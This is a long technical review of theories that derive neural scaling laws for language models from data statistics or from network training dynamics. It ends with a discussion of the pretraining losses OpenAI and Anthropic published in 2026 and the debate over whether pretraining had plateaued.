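Michaud and colleagues also built a data set to satisfy their assumptions, using 500 versions of a puzzle in which the network had to tell whether three particular bits out of 100 contained an odd or even number of ones. The frequencies of the versions followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each version quite suddenly, while the average loss fell smoothly as a power law. But the exponents often differed from the predictions. For training steps, the predicted exponent was 0.29 and the measured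 one was 0.45, because the networks learned rare versions faster than expected. For data, the exponent was well above the prediction when α was small. Michaud and colleagues attributed this second discrepancy to stopping the training early to avoid overfitting, since the number of versions learned did follow the theory. Given such large discrepancies on data designed to fit the theory, the predicted exponents are unlikely to be exact for language.

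For language, they used the Pythia models, which were trained on about 300 billion tokens. The first six models followed a power law in size with an exponent of 0.083. The seventh and largest, with 6.4 billion parameters outside the embeddings, did not fit the line, so they left it out. To look for quanta, they took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped those whose predictions would respond similarly to small changes in the model's parameters. Many groups had a recognizable theme. Group size fell with rank, with a slope of −1.24, whereas the theory required −1.083.

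Michaud and colleagues considered this within the margin of error, which they put at 0.2 or more. Such a wide margin makes the test very weak, because even a margin of 0.2 allows any α from 0.04 to 0.44, so a tenfold increase in parameters could lower the reducible loss by anywhere from 9 to 64 percent. On the puzzle data, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave about −1.1. Most tokens also improved gradually over several model sizes, not suddenly at one. This is consistent with the theory if those tokens depend on many quanta, but Michaud and colleagues conceded that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation.

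*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) addresses two of these weaknesses. It derives the power law of frequencies that Michaud and colleagues assumed, and in its model, networks learn many quanta gradually and in parallel.

The quantization model has no break apart from the floor, because it sums over infinitely many quanta. A finite list, like that of the 500 puzzles, would produce a break, but the theory gives no reason to choose any particular length for language. More practically, the theory suggests that researchers could forecast the scale at which models would acquire a skill if they could estimate how often that skill would help to predict the training text.

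### A list of patterns that ends

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, did make the list finite. They started from the spectrum of a data set, which lists how much the data vary along each of several uncorrelated directions, from largest to smallest. In collections of small photographs and of Wikipedia articles, the spectrum followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude, with no gap separating useful patterns from noise.

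Their model has M hidden features, whose variances fall as k^(−(1+α)). A learner sees T examples through N random mixtures of those features and fits a linear rule to them. With the right safeguard against overfitting, the simulated loss closely follows this formula:

L = L₀ · [(1/N + 1/T)^α − (1/M)^α]

When M is very large, the last term vanishes and the familiar behaviour remains, including the plateau when only one resource grows. Increasing both resources at the same rate works best, as Hoffmann and colleagues had found for language models.

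The term with M produces a different break: the reducible loss falls faster as the model and the data set approach the size of the hidden list, so the line bends downward. If the training answers contain no errors, the loss drops to zero once both exceed M. If the answers contain random errors, the loss continues to fall as 1/T, which is faster than before for exponents below 1, like all those fitted to language. However, little remains to be gained at the end of the spectrum. Maloney and colleagues were unsure whether their assumption of independent errors suits a model that predicts text.

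In a language model, the unpredictability of text adds a floor to this loss, which makes M very hard to find. For example, suppose the total loss is 1 + 10·(x^(−0.5) − 0.01), where x is the combined scale of model and data, until the hidden list runs out at x = 10,000. The loss then stays at 1. Up to that point it equals 0.9 + 10·x^(−0.5), so an analyst would find a perfect power law with a floor of 0.9 and predict a loss of 0.91 at x = 1,000,000. Even perfectly precise measurements below x = 10,000 would not reveal the break, because the term with M is a constant and the fit includes it in the floor. Maloney and colleagues proposed fitting their formula to larger language models to measure M, but this could work only if researchers knew the floor from another source.

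Measuring the spectrum directly doesn't solve the problem either, because its measured length depends on how it is measured. The spectrum of the raw data ends at the number of values in each example, which was 3,072 for the photographs. But when Maloney and colleagues passed the photographs through a layer of random nonlinear units, the power law extended further, up to the number of units or examples, whichever was smaller. The intrinsic dimension doesn't help, because in their simulations it depended on α and not on M.

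Like Dennard's theory, this one contains a fixed quantity, M, that eventually matters. Engineers could calculate the thermal voltage from a chip's temperature, but nobody knows M for language. Maloney and colleagues could say only that language models had shown no sign of reaching it by 2022. Their learner also has fixed features, while a real network learns its own.

### Exponents from two statistics of language

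In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) were the first to predict a language model's scaling exponent from measured properties of its text and test the prediction quantitatively. They considered only the effect of the amount of data, using models large enough, and trained for long enough, not to limit the loss.

Their theory assumes that more data lets a model use words from further back. It needs two statistics:

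- **Entropy exponent, γ.** The next token becomes easier to predict as one reads more of the preceding text. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens approaches its final value as n^(−γ).
- **Correlation exponent, β.** Two tokens that are n places apart are statistically related, for example because they belong to the same topic. The strength of the strongest such relation falls as n^(−β).

A sample of P tokens contains random coincidences, whose typical size shrinks as P^(−1/2). A model can detect a relation across n tokens only if the relation is stronger than those coincidences. Since the strength of such relations falls as n^(−β), the greatest usable distance grows as P^(1/(2β)). If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that distance, its reducible loss is the uncertainty that remains at that distance. This uncertainty falls as n^(−γ), so the loss falls as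 P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They counted pairs of tokens to find β. There are too many possible contexts to find γ by counting, so they estimated it from a trained model's losses at different positions in the text. Different kinds of model gave consistent values of γ. They then compared the formula with the losses of GPT-2-style models trained on increasing amounts of text.

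| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Observed, 5 smallest training sets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, 8 smallest | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Observed, 12 smallest | 0.149 to 0.175 | only 8 sizes |

The agreement is impressive because the formula has no constants that could be adjusted to improve it. The theory also correctly predicted that the loss would fall faster on TinyStories than on WikiText. Ten times as much text should cut the reducible loss by about 35 percent on TinyStories and 28 percent on WikiText.

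Cagnetta and colleagues also compared the curves of loss against amount of data for each context length n. The theory implies that these curves should coincide if one multiplies each loss by n^γ and divides the amount of data by n^(2β). They did, and the match visibly worsened when Cagnetta and colleagues moved β outside its measured range. One result, for a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, did not fit. That model's curves coincided best with β between 0.6 and 0.7. A β of 0.65 would imply an exponent of 0.25, but the model's overall loss was still compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues did not explain the discrepancy.

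Cagnetta and colleagues also checked the assumption of quick learning. For contexts of up to 12 tokens, the models approached the best possible loss faster than the overall loss fell, as the theory requires. If this stopped being true, the slower process would set the exponent and the line would flatten. They expect simple networks with few layers to fail this condition. They leave open whether some other architecture could beat the formula, since one type of network does so on artificial languages. Such an architecture would change the exponent and not only the coefficient.

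The WikiText result is less certain than it looks in the table. The central value of γ comes from a fit to three points, and β from a fit to six. For both datasets, Cagnetta and colleagues fitted straight lines to the total loss without subtracting a floor, so the observed values are local exponents. On TinyStories, these exponents shrink as the fit includes larger training sets, as they would if the loss were beginning to approach a floor.

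Cagnetta and colleagues expect a flattening for another reason, which is that the usable distance approaches the longest context the model can read. The models in these tests read at most a few hundred tokens, and developers can postpone the break by lengthening the context. With the measured values of β, extending the usable distance from 30 to 100,000 tokens would take roughly 2 to 4 million times as much text. The limit is therefore far off for models with today's long contexts, if correlations keep falling at the same rate.

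In WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. Cagnetta and colleagues used only the first, because their training sets were too small for models to use longer distances. Under their theory, the exponent of the loss should change once models have enough data to pass that point. If the exponent of the correlations doubled there while γ stayed the same, the exponent of the loss would halve. This source of a break can be measured in the text before any model reaches it, unlike the hidden list of Maloney and colleagues. Counting pairs of tokens in a much larger collection could reveal further bends, although γ at long distances would still have to come from trained models.

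The tests were much smaller than the training runs of frontier models. Most used a model with 98 million parameters, and the largest GPT-2-style model had 600 million. The greatest usable distance was a few tens of tokens, or a few sentences. Leading developers train on trillions of tokens, with contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, and Cagnetta and colleagues say it is an open question whether their account applies at that scale. Their models were also trained on the same text 8 to 20 times or more, so the results apply when data is scarce and do not predict what happens when parameters or computing power run short.

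### From word frequencies to loss

Dębowski (2025), in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*, derived scaling from an even simpler property of text. The argument links four regularities:

1. **Zipf's law:** the frequency of the k-th most common word falls roughly as a power of k.
2. **Heaps' law:** the number of different words in a text of t words therefore grows as t^β, with β below 1, because new words become rarer.
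3. **Hilberg's hypothesis:** the total information in a text contains a part that also grows as t^β, in addition to a part that grows in proportion to its length.
4. **Neural scaling:** the reducible loss falls as a power of the amount of data and of the size of the model.

In an artificial language that illustrates the links, each token names a numbered fact and gives its value, yes or no. Some facts come up far more often than others, as in Zipf's law. A reader has to guess a fact's value the first time it appears but knows it afterwards. The number of distinct facts in a text of t tokens grows as t^β. If β is 0.8, ten times as much text contains about 6.3 times as many facts, and new ones turn up 37 percent less often. The loss from unknown facts therefore falls as t^(−(1−β)), which is t^(−0.2) in this example. For a model that can store only n facts, it falls as n^(−(1−β)/β). These are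 the exponents of the quantization model in another notation, with facts in place of quanta.

For real text, Dębowski cites an estimate of β ≈ 0.8, obtained by compressing collections of billions of tokens. The formulas then give exponents of 0.2 for data and 0.25 for parameters, about two and three times the values Kaplan and colleagues measured. The theory also requires the parameter exponent to be larger than the data exponent, but Kaplan and colleagues found the opposite.

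Dębowski's general theorem is weaker but covers a much wider class of texts. It sets a minimum for the loss, so the exponents can be at most 1 − β and (1 − β)/β. The measurements of Kaplan and colleagues satisfy those limits. If β is 0.8, both exponents fitted by Hoffmann and colleagues exceed them, and the refitted values are larger still. Either β is lower for their text, the fits are wrong, or the theorem doesn't apply. It might not apply because it concerns the least favourable test text rather than the average, and because it measures a model's size by the information it stores. Dębowski warns that the number of parameters is an imperfect guide to this.

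The derivation does not predict a scale at which the power law should end. It implies that a bend in the earlier laws could also bend the loss curve, and Dębowski lists several known departures from those laws, including word frequencies that follow two power laws instead of one. Cagnetta and colleagues call the underlying model highly stylized and question how well it captures long-range relations in language. Dębowski replies in a later revision that the step from Hilberg's hypothesis to neural scaling does not need their assumption about correlations. Both accounts attribute the power law to the text, although experiments on random graphs have produced power-law losses from data without a power law.

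Dębowski also acknowledges that theoretical derivations "probably cannot fully explain" the enormous variation in measured exponents between studies, and sometimes within one study. No derivation of this kind has yet produced a satisfactory law for computing power, the input that most forecasts of AI progress rely on.

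## Theories that derive neural scaling from the network and its training

A second family of theories does yield a law for computing power. *Neural Scaling Universality*, a June 2026 position paper by Yizhou Liu, Jeff Gore and several co-authors, argues that nearly all language models share the features that set their exponents, and that the training text has little influence on those exponents. It combines three mechanisms, under which one part of the reducible loss falls as the −1/3 power of training time, a second in inverse proportion to the network's width, and a third in inverse proportion to its depth.

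### Why confident predictions are slow to learn

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. A token that scores 2 higher than another is about 7 times as likely, and one that scores 7 higher is about 1,100 times as likely. To give one token a probability near 1, the model must score it far above all the others.

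Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal One-third Time Scaling in Learning Peaked Distributions*, studied how fast that spread can grow. Their toy model is a single layer followed by softmax, and it learns to imitate a fixed layer of the same kind. It soon ranks the tokens correctly, and from then on mainly the spread of its scores, β, has to increase. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, give a simple version of the argument:

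1. The remaining errors come mostly from near ties, where the two highest scores differ by about 1 or less. Doubling β doubles every difference, which halves the share of near ties. The loss therefore falls as 1/β.
2. Training follows the slope of the loss, which falls as 1/β².
3. If β grows at a rate proportional to 1/β², then β³ grows in proportion to training time. So β grows as the 1/3 power of time, and the loss falls as the −1/3 power.

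Halving this part of the loss takes eight times as much training time. Training time here is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, so it is proportional to the number of steps only if the learning rate is constant. The argument doesn't depend on word frequencies, only on the text being varied enough to include ties of every degree of closeness.

The law holds only while the spread is large enough to concentrate the predictions on a few tokens but still far below the target spread that would match the data. Once the spread gets close to that target, the loss approaches its final value exponentially, which is faster than any power law. In simulations with a large target, the loss fell as β^(−1.15) and its slope as β^(−2.26), which together imply a time exponent of about 0.35. A small classifier of handwritten digits and toy networks with extra layers also gave exponents near 1/3.

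For language, Liu and colleagues used copies of the open Pythia models saved at different stages of training. They fitted a constant plus a power law to each model's loss, and the exponents were close to 1/3. After they subtracted each model's constant, the loss curves for different model sizes coincided. The OLMo models, another open family, behaved similarly.

The Pythia models follow the power law over a longer stretch of training than the derivation can account for. Liu and colleagues estimated that the spread of a model's output scores must reach at least 6.87 to match the predictability of text, if the scores follow a bell curve, and that predictions count as peaked above a spread of about 4.55. The first value is only 1.5 times the second, and training time grows as the cube of the spread, so the power law would cover little more than a threefold range of training time if the spread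 needed is near that minimum. The Pythia fits cover more than a hundredfold range. This comparison is rough because real scores do not follow a bell curve. The spread of the Pythia models' scores also stopped growing partway through training, while the loss continued along the same power law. Liu and colleagues attribute the later progress to changes in the direction of the weights, which their derivation does not cover.

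### From the output layer to attention

The September 2026 extension addresses both problems. Attention layers also use softmax, to set how much weight each earlier token gets. Liu and colleagues showed in toy models that any softmax that has to produce peaked outputs slows training in the same way, wherever it is in the network. Near ties dominate the error for almost any reasonable measure of loss, so the exponent stays at 1/3.

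In the largest Pythia model, the scores in some attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) kept growing as roughly the 1/3 power of time late in training, after the output scores had stopped doing so. The attention in some heads was also extremely peaked, which leaves more room for a long power law. To test this directly, Liu and colleagues trained a 160-million-parameter model to copy another model's raw scores, so that the output softmax played no part. The output scores soon levelled off, but some attention scores kept growing and the last part of the loss curve fell with an exponent close to 1/3, so the output layer cannot be the only bottleneck.

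The new mechanism gives the same exponent but changes the conditions under which the law would break. The February paper suggested that a model might escape the 1/3 law if it stopped choosing among the whole vocabulary at once. If attention is the bottleneck, that redesign would not be enough, and designers would have to reduce how sharply attention needs to focus.

In *A Boundary-Layer Mechanism for One-Third Scaling in Online Softmax Classification*, Kühn, Thelge and Rosenow (2026) also derived one-third scaling for a single softmax. They included the noise of training on small batches, which Liu and colleagues left out, but did not test the result on language models.

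### Width and overlapping features

A network of width m represents each token or concept as a direction in an m-dimensional space. Only m directions can be at right angles to one another, but a model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens with a width of at most a few thousand. Many directions therefore overlap, which researchers call superposition.

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) derives a loss from that overlap. When many directions spread out as evenly as possible in a network of width m, the squared overlap between two of them is about 1/m. An active feature adds a false signal to the others in proportion to the overlap, and the loss depends on the square of that error. The loss therefore falls as 1/m, so doubling the width halves it.

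They tested this on toy networks that had to compress and restore up to 10,240 features, using a training penalty to control how much the features' directions overlapped. With little overlap, a network kept only the most common features, and the loss was the total frequency of the missing ones, as in the data-based theories. With strong overlap, the loss fell as roughly 1/m whether the frequencies followed a power law, an exponential curve or a straight line, unless the data were very skewed. When the frequency of the kth feature fell as k^(−α), the measured exponent was about the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), so it depended on the data once α exceeded 1.5. For tokens in real text, α is close to 1.

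In four families of open models with up to about 70 billion parameters, the overlaps in the output layer shrank roughly as 1/m, and the loss had a fitted width exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04. Liu and colleagues inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 for Hoffmann and colleagues' models. Both values are about two standard errors below 1. Wider models also tend to have more layers, so these exponents do not isolate the effect of width. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the measurements support this account of the output layer but do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

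### Depth and averaged errors

A transformer, the usual design for language models, passes each token's representation through ℓ layers, each of which adds a correction. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) compared three accounts of what additional layers do.

- **Building abstractions:** each layer works on the output of the one before to form higher-level concepts. Easy tokens should then need fewer layers.
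- **Following a smooth path:** the layers are small steps along a curve, as when a computer solves an equation of motion. The typical loss then falls as 1/ℓ³ after full training.
- **Averaging:** many layers make similar attempts at the same correction, each with its own error. Averaging ℓ independent errors shrinks the typical error as 1/√ℓ, and the loss, which depends on its square, falls as 1/ℓ.

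In a 24-layer Pythia model, the middle layers changed 99.6 percent of tokens by similar, small amounts. The other 0.4 percent stopped changing early and were mostly the first tokens of documents. This is evidence against a hierarchy in which most layers add a new level of abstraction. Successive changes also pointed in nearly unrelated directions, which is evidence against a smooth path.

Liu and colleagues then fitted separate terms for width, depth and data to the results that Besiroglu and colleagues had recovered from Hoffmann and colleagues' graph. They left out the 40 runs with the highest losses and, from the remaining 203, obtained exponents of 0.98 ± 0.08 for width, 1.2 ± 0.3 for depth and 0.30 ± 0.01 for data. The depth exponent is compatible with averaging and far from 3, but it is too uncertain to exclude other mechanisms with exponents near 1, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.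 They also acknowledge that they proposed the three-term formula without deriving it.

### The law for compute

*Neural Scaling Universality* adds the three terms and a floor. The law for compute, C, then follows in three steps:

1. A transformer has about 12·m²·ℓ parameters. For a fixed number of parameters, N, the width and depth terms add up to the least when m and ℓ grow in proportion. Each then grows as N^(1/3), so their combined loss falls as N^(−1/3).
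2. If the model reads each token once, training time is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, D. The training term therefore falls as D^(−1/3).
3. Compute is about 6·N·D. Because both terms have the same exponent, N and D should each grow as C^(1/2), and the reducible loss falls as C^(−1/6).

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−1/6), a reduction of about 32 percent. Halving the reducible loss takes 64 times as much compute, and removing 90 percent of it takes a million times as much. When compute is allocated optimally, incomplete training accounts for half of the reducible loss, limited width for a third and limited depth for a sixth.

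This agrees well with earlier fits. The compute exponent is 0.155 in the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues and 0.178 in the refit, so tenfold compute removes 30 or 34 percent of the reducible loss. The prediction that N and D grow equally also matches. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) recovered the original data points again and found that the best model size grows as about C^0.50, with a confidence interval about 0.045 wide. However, any theory with equal exponents for model size and data gives 1/2, and all these data predate the theory.

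Forecasting the loss also requires the floor and the coefficients, which the theory does not provide. With the exponents fixed, Liu and Gore's fit to the same data gives a floor of 1.785 if width and depth have separate terms, and 1.762 if one term covers model size. The second version predicts a loss of 1.80 for a model with 10 trillion parameters trained on 200 trillion tokens, between the 1.75 and 1.84 predicted by the two earlier formulas. Only 0.036 of that loss would be reducible. The two floors differ by 0.023, so choosing one over the other changes the estimate of how much the loss could still fall by more than half.

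### The fits to three model families

Liu and Gore fitted the formula with the theoretical exponents, then fitted it again with most of the exponents free. Farseer, from *Predictable Scale* (2025), is a third family of models.

| Data | Used in the fit | Left out | Exponents when free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, training time | 8 models | First one or two checkpoints of each | 0.31 to 0.37 in four models |
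| Pythia, width and depth | 6 models | The 2 smallest models | Not reported |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 235 of 245 runs | 10 with the least data | Width 0.87 ± 0.06, depth 0.97 ± 0.20, data 0.34 ± 0.01 |
| Farseer | 324 of 404 runs | 80 with the highest loss | Size 0.30 ± 0.01, data 0.349 ± 0.009 |

The time law has the best support. The Pythia test of width and depth is very weak, because it fits three constants to six models whose widths differ by a factor of only about five. Liu and Gore call this part less conclusive. The Farseer models all have the same ratio of width to depth, so they cannot be used to separate the effects of width and depth.

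The theory describes large, well-trained models, so leaving out small or briefly trained ones is reasonable, but the theory does not specify where that range begins. For the last two data sets, Liu and Gore fixed the exponents at their theoretical values and then chose the cut-off that gave the smallest standard errors. This tends to favour runs that agree with the theory. Even so, when the size exponent for Farseer is fitted freely, it is about three standard errors below 1/3.

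*Predictable Scale* replaces the additive formula with one whose data exponent changes with model size, and reports that the new formula fits and extrapolates better. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compared the two formulas on 117 models trained on program code. The newer formula had a slightly smaller average error (0.82 percent instead of 1.03 percent) and implied a floor of zero instead of 0.22. The additive formula gave exponents of 0.298 for data and 0.485 for model size. Because code differs greatly from ordinary text, a data exponent near 1/3 gives the universality hypothesis some support, but a size exponent near 1/2 counts against it.

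### Do exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 both support 1/3?

*Neural Scaling Universality* cites two data exponents close to 1/3 as support, the 0.28 that Hoffmann and colleagues published and the 0.37 from a refit by Besiroglu and colleagues. But both are fits to the same experiments, and the refit corrects an error in the original. The February paper had also suggested that 0.28 falls short of 1/3 because Hoffmann and colleagues varied their learning rates, so that data and training time were not exactly proportional. That effect may be real, but the refit suggests that the shortfall came mainly from the fitting error.

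Later analyses of these experiments produced further values.

| Analysis of the same experiments | Data exponent |
|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, published | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 5 outliers removed | 0.37 |
| Liu and colleagues' depth study, 40 highest losses removed | 0.30 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality*, 10 smallest data sets removed | 0.34 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, a separate fit for each model size | mostly 0.3 to 0.6, average 0.41 |

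The last row is from Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov's *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026). Their separate fits had about a sixth of the squared error of the additive formula but used many more constants. Their results also depended considerably on which range of data they included. The two fits by Liu's group show the same problem, because their exponents, 0.30 and 0.34, differ by several times the stated errors of 0.01. The experiments are therefore compatible with an exponent of 1/3 but cannot distinguish it from nearby values such as 0.3 or 0.4.

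### Power laws from random graphs

Barkeshli and colleagues also tested whether a power law in the loss requires one in the data. They built a network of about 8,000 points joined at random by about 50,000 links. They then generated sequences by moving from point to point, choosing among the available links with equal probability. Each point has about 13 neighbours, so the next step is unpredictable but limited to a few options. All points occur about equally often, and correlations between steps decay exponentially with distance, so the sequences contain no power law.

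Small transformers trained to predict the next point still had a loss that fell as a power law toward a floor, the unavoidable uncertainty of the walk. An exponential curve had about 24 times the squared error of the power law when the amount of data, D, varied, and about 7 times when model size varied. Counting how often each step occurs would reduce the loss above the floor as 1/D, faster than the transformers did. This suggests that the exponent depends on how networks learn and not just on how much information a sample contains.

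The experiment refutes the claim that power-law loss always needs power-law data. It doesn't show that such data have no influence on language models, and the exponents do depend on the data. Barkeshli and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on increasingly realistic sequences:

| Training data | Size exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random graph, 1,000 points | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Random graph, about 8,000 points | 1.03 | 0.75 |
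| Text generated from the frequencies of adjacent token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The size exponents need not equal 1/3, because these networks varied in width but not in depth. With two layers, the number of parameters grows somewhere between the first and second power of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/width would give a size exponent between 1/2 and 1. Most of the values are in that range. But the size exponent is 0.98 for the text built from token pairs and 0.50 for the real text, even though both use the same vocabulary and the same kind of network. If width scaling barely depended on the data, these two exponents should be similar.

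The data exponents are less damaging to the universality hypothesis. They fall toward 1/3 as the sequences become more like language and therefore more predictable, and a four-layer transformer on web text gave 0.36. A defender could say that these models are too small or their predictions too flat for the 1/3 law to apply. In other runs on web text, which set initial weights and learning rates more conventionally, the model-size exponent was 0.35 instead of 0.50. Other settings differed too, but if the change holds up, training details can alter exponents as well as coefficients. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that ideal training at every size might remove the power law in model size, since small models often fail because they are hard to train rather than because they lack capacity.

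### What would end the law

*Neural Scaling Universality* argues that pretraining is limited by the number of training steps. On this view, more data has helped mainly because developers use each token about once, so adding data also added steps. Once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes over it could continue to lower the loss along the same power law. Most forecasts of a plateau from lack of text instead treat unique data as an input that runs out.

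This claim is a conjecture about a possible workaround for the shortage of data, and the derivation does not establish it. The derivation assumes that every step uses fresh examples, and it has no term for memorization of repeated text. It also gives no way to calculate when a collection is varied enough or how many passes would work.

Each of the three laws depends on a condition, and the direction of the break depends on which one fails.

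| Law | Condition | If the condition fails |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Some softmax must still become much more peaked | The loss falls faster, toward its final value |
| Width | Features far outnumber dimensions | Overlap disappears and the loss falls faster |
| Depth | Errors in different layers are independent | Averaging stops helping and the loss flattens |

The theory does not predict the scale at which any of these breaks would occur. The width law would visibly steepen once the width became a sizeable fraction of the number of features. That would take tens of thousands of dimensions if the features are single tokens, and more if they include abstract concepts, whose number is unknown. Errors shared by many layers would limit the gain from depth, but nobody has measured how large they are. Apart from the floor, the theory gives no reason to expect the overall power law to flatten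 soon.

*Neural Scaling Universality* does imply an earlier bend. It suggests that the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues derived from language statistics describe early training, when predictions are still flat, and that the exponent then rises to 1/3. Cagnetta and colleagues' own slope on children's stories became shallower with more data, but they did not subtract the loss floor, which could explain the change.

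Liu and colleagues also suggest ways to improve on the law. An optimizer that changes the weights more effectively than following the slope of the loss could increase the time exponent, and a network whose layers built on one another could gain more from depth. Muon, a newer optimizer, has so far been faster than the usual one only by a constant factor, with a similar exponent.

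## Pretraining loss at leading laboratories, 2022 to 2026

The scaling laws for language models describe pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token across a large body of text. By late 2024, some people close to the leading laboratories believed that making this stage larger no longer brought worthwhile improvements. Outsiders could not check this because the companies did not publish comparable losses for successive models. OpenAI and Anthropic published such losses in November and December 2026.

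### The case for a plateau

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left to start another AI company, told Reuters in November 2024 that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The same month, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In a December 2024 conference talk, Sutskever argued that pretraining as developers knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on.

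The argument based on the limited supply of internet text would be sound if developers had no other source of text and gained nothing from training on the same text again. The report about Orion is weaker evidence, because the power law predicts only a modest gain from one larger model. In the fits to Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss.

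Sebastian Raschka, who writes textbooks on language models, disagreed throughout 2025 that pretraining had plateaued. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026), he recalls arguing that it had merely become boring. Attention had moved to reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good answers.

### OpenAI's thirteen models

On 22 November 2026 Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The losses are for the models after pretraining and before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI had used such code before and, according to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, keeps it out of the training data and trusts it more than public tests, whose questions often appear in training data.

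*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. The loss barely moved for almost three years after GPT-4, except in GPT-4.5, a larger model, which had a loss of 0.876. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) gives about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.902 for o3, and in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

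Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, and later models went below 0.8. A model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732* (2026), in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, reports a loss of 0.732 for a model that OpenAI has not released. Loss can be converted to the average (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct next token, which rose from 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to 40 percent for GPT-4 and 48 percent for the unreleased model.

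Cotra and Denain, at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the loss of the released models, which fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. METR now estimates that the second rate is between four and ten times the first, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

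The first of METR's lines also does not show how flat the middle of the series was. Most of the early decline came between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and from GPT-4 in March 2023 to o3 in April 2025 the loss fell by only about 0.004 a year. Some of those points may not be separate pretraining runs, since GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have the same loss and may share a base model.

Sutskever was therefore right about most of OpenAI's models at the time, and Raschka is right that the flattening did not last. A loss of 0.90 was not a limit, since GPT-4.5, a larger model, had already gone below it in early 2025, but OpenAI's next models went back to about the old loss.

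### Anthropic's curve

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, replied on 4 December. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Techkoll, METR thinks Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. The change is less clear partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

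The steady decline in Anthropic's pretraining loss is the best evidence against a general plateau before 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic could both draw on the same public internet, so if a shortage of text had stopped OpenAI's progress, it should have slowed Anthropic's too.

The two companies' losses are not directly comparable, because each company measures loss on its own code and uses its own tokenizer. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. oaoage reports that only the slopes can be compared. The slopes must be compared as percentage declines, because splitting the same text into 20 percent more tokens makes both the loss and its absolute yearly fall about a sixth smaller. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose a measure that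 corrects for differences in tokenization, but outsiders cannot apply it to private code.

### Why capability indices show no matching break

Kaplan values loss for research because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But the pretrained model's loss does not measure what the model later learns in reinforcement learning. The comparison in oaoage uses AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number.

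| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss fell by 0.002. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points below o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

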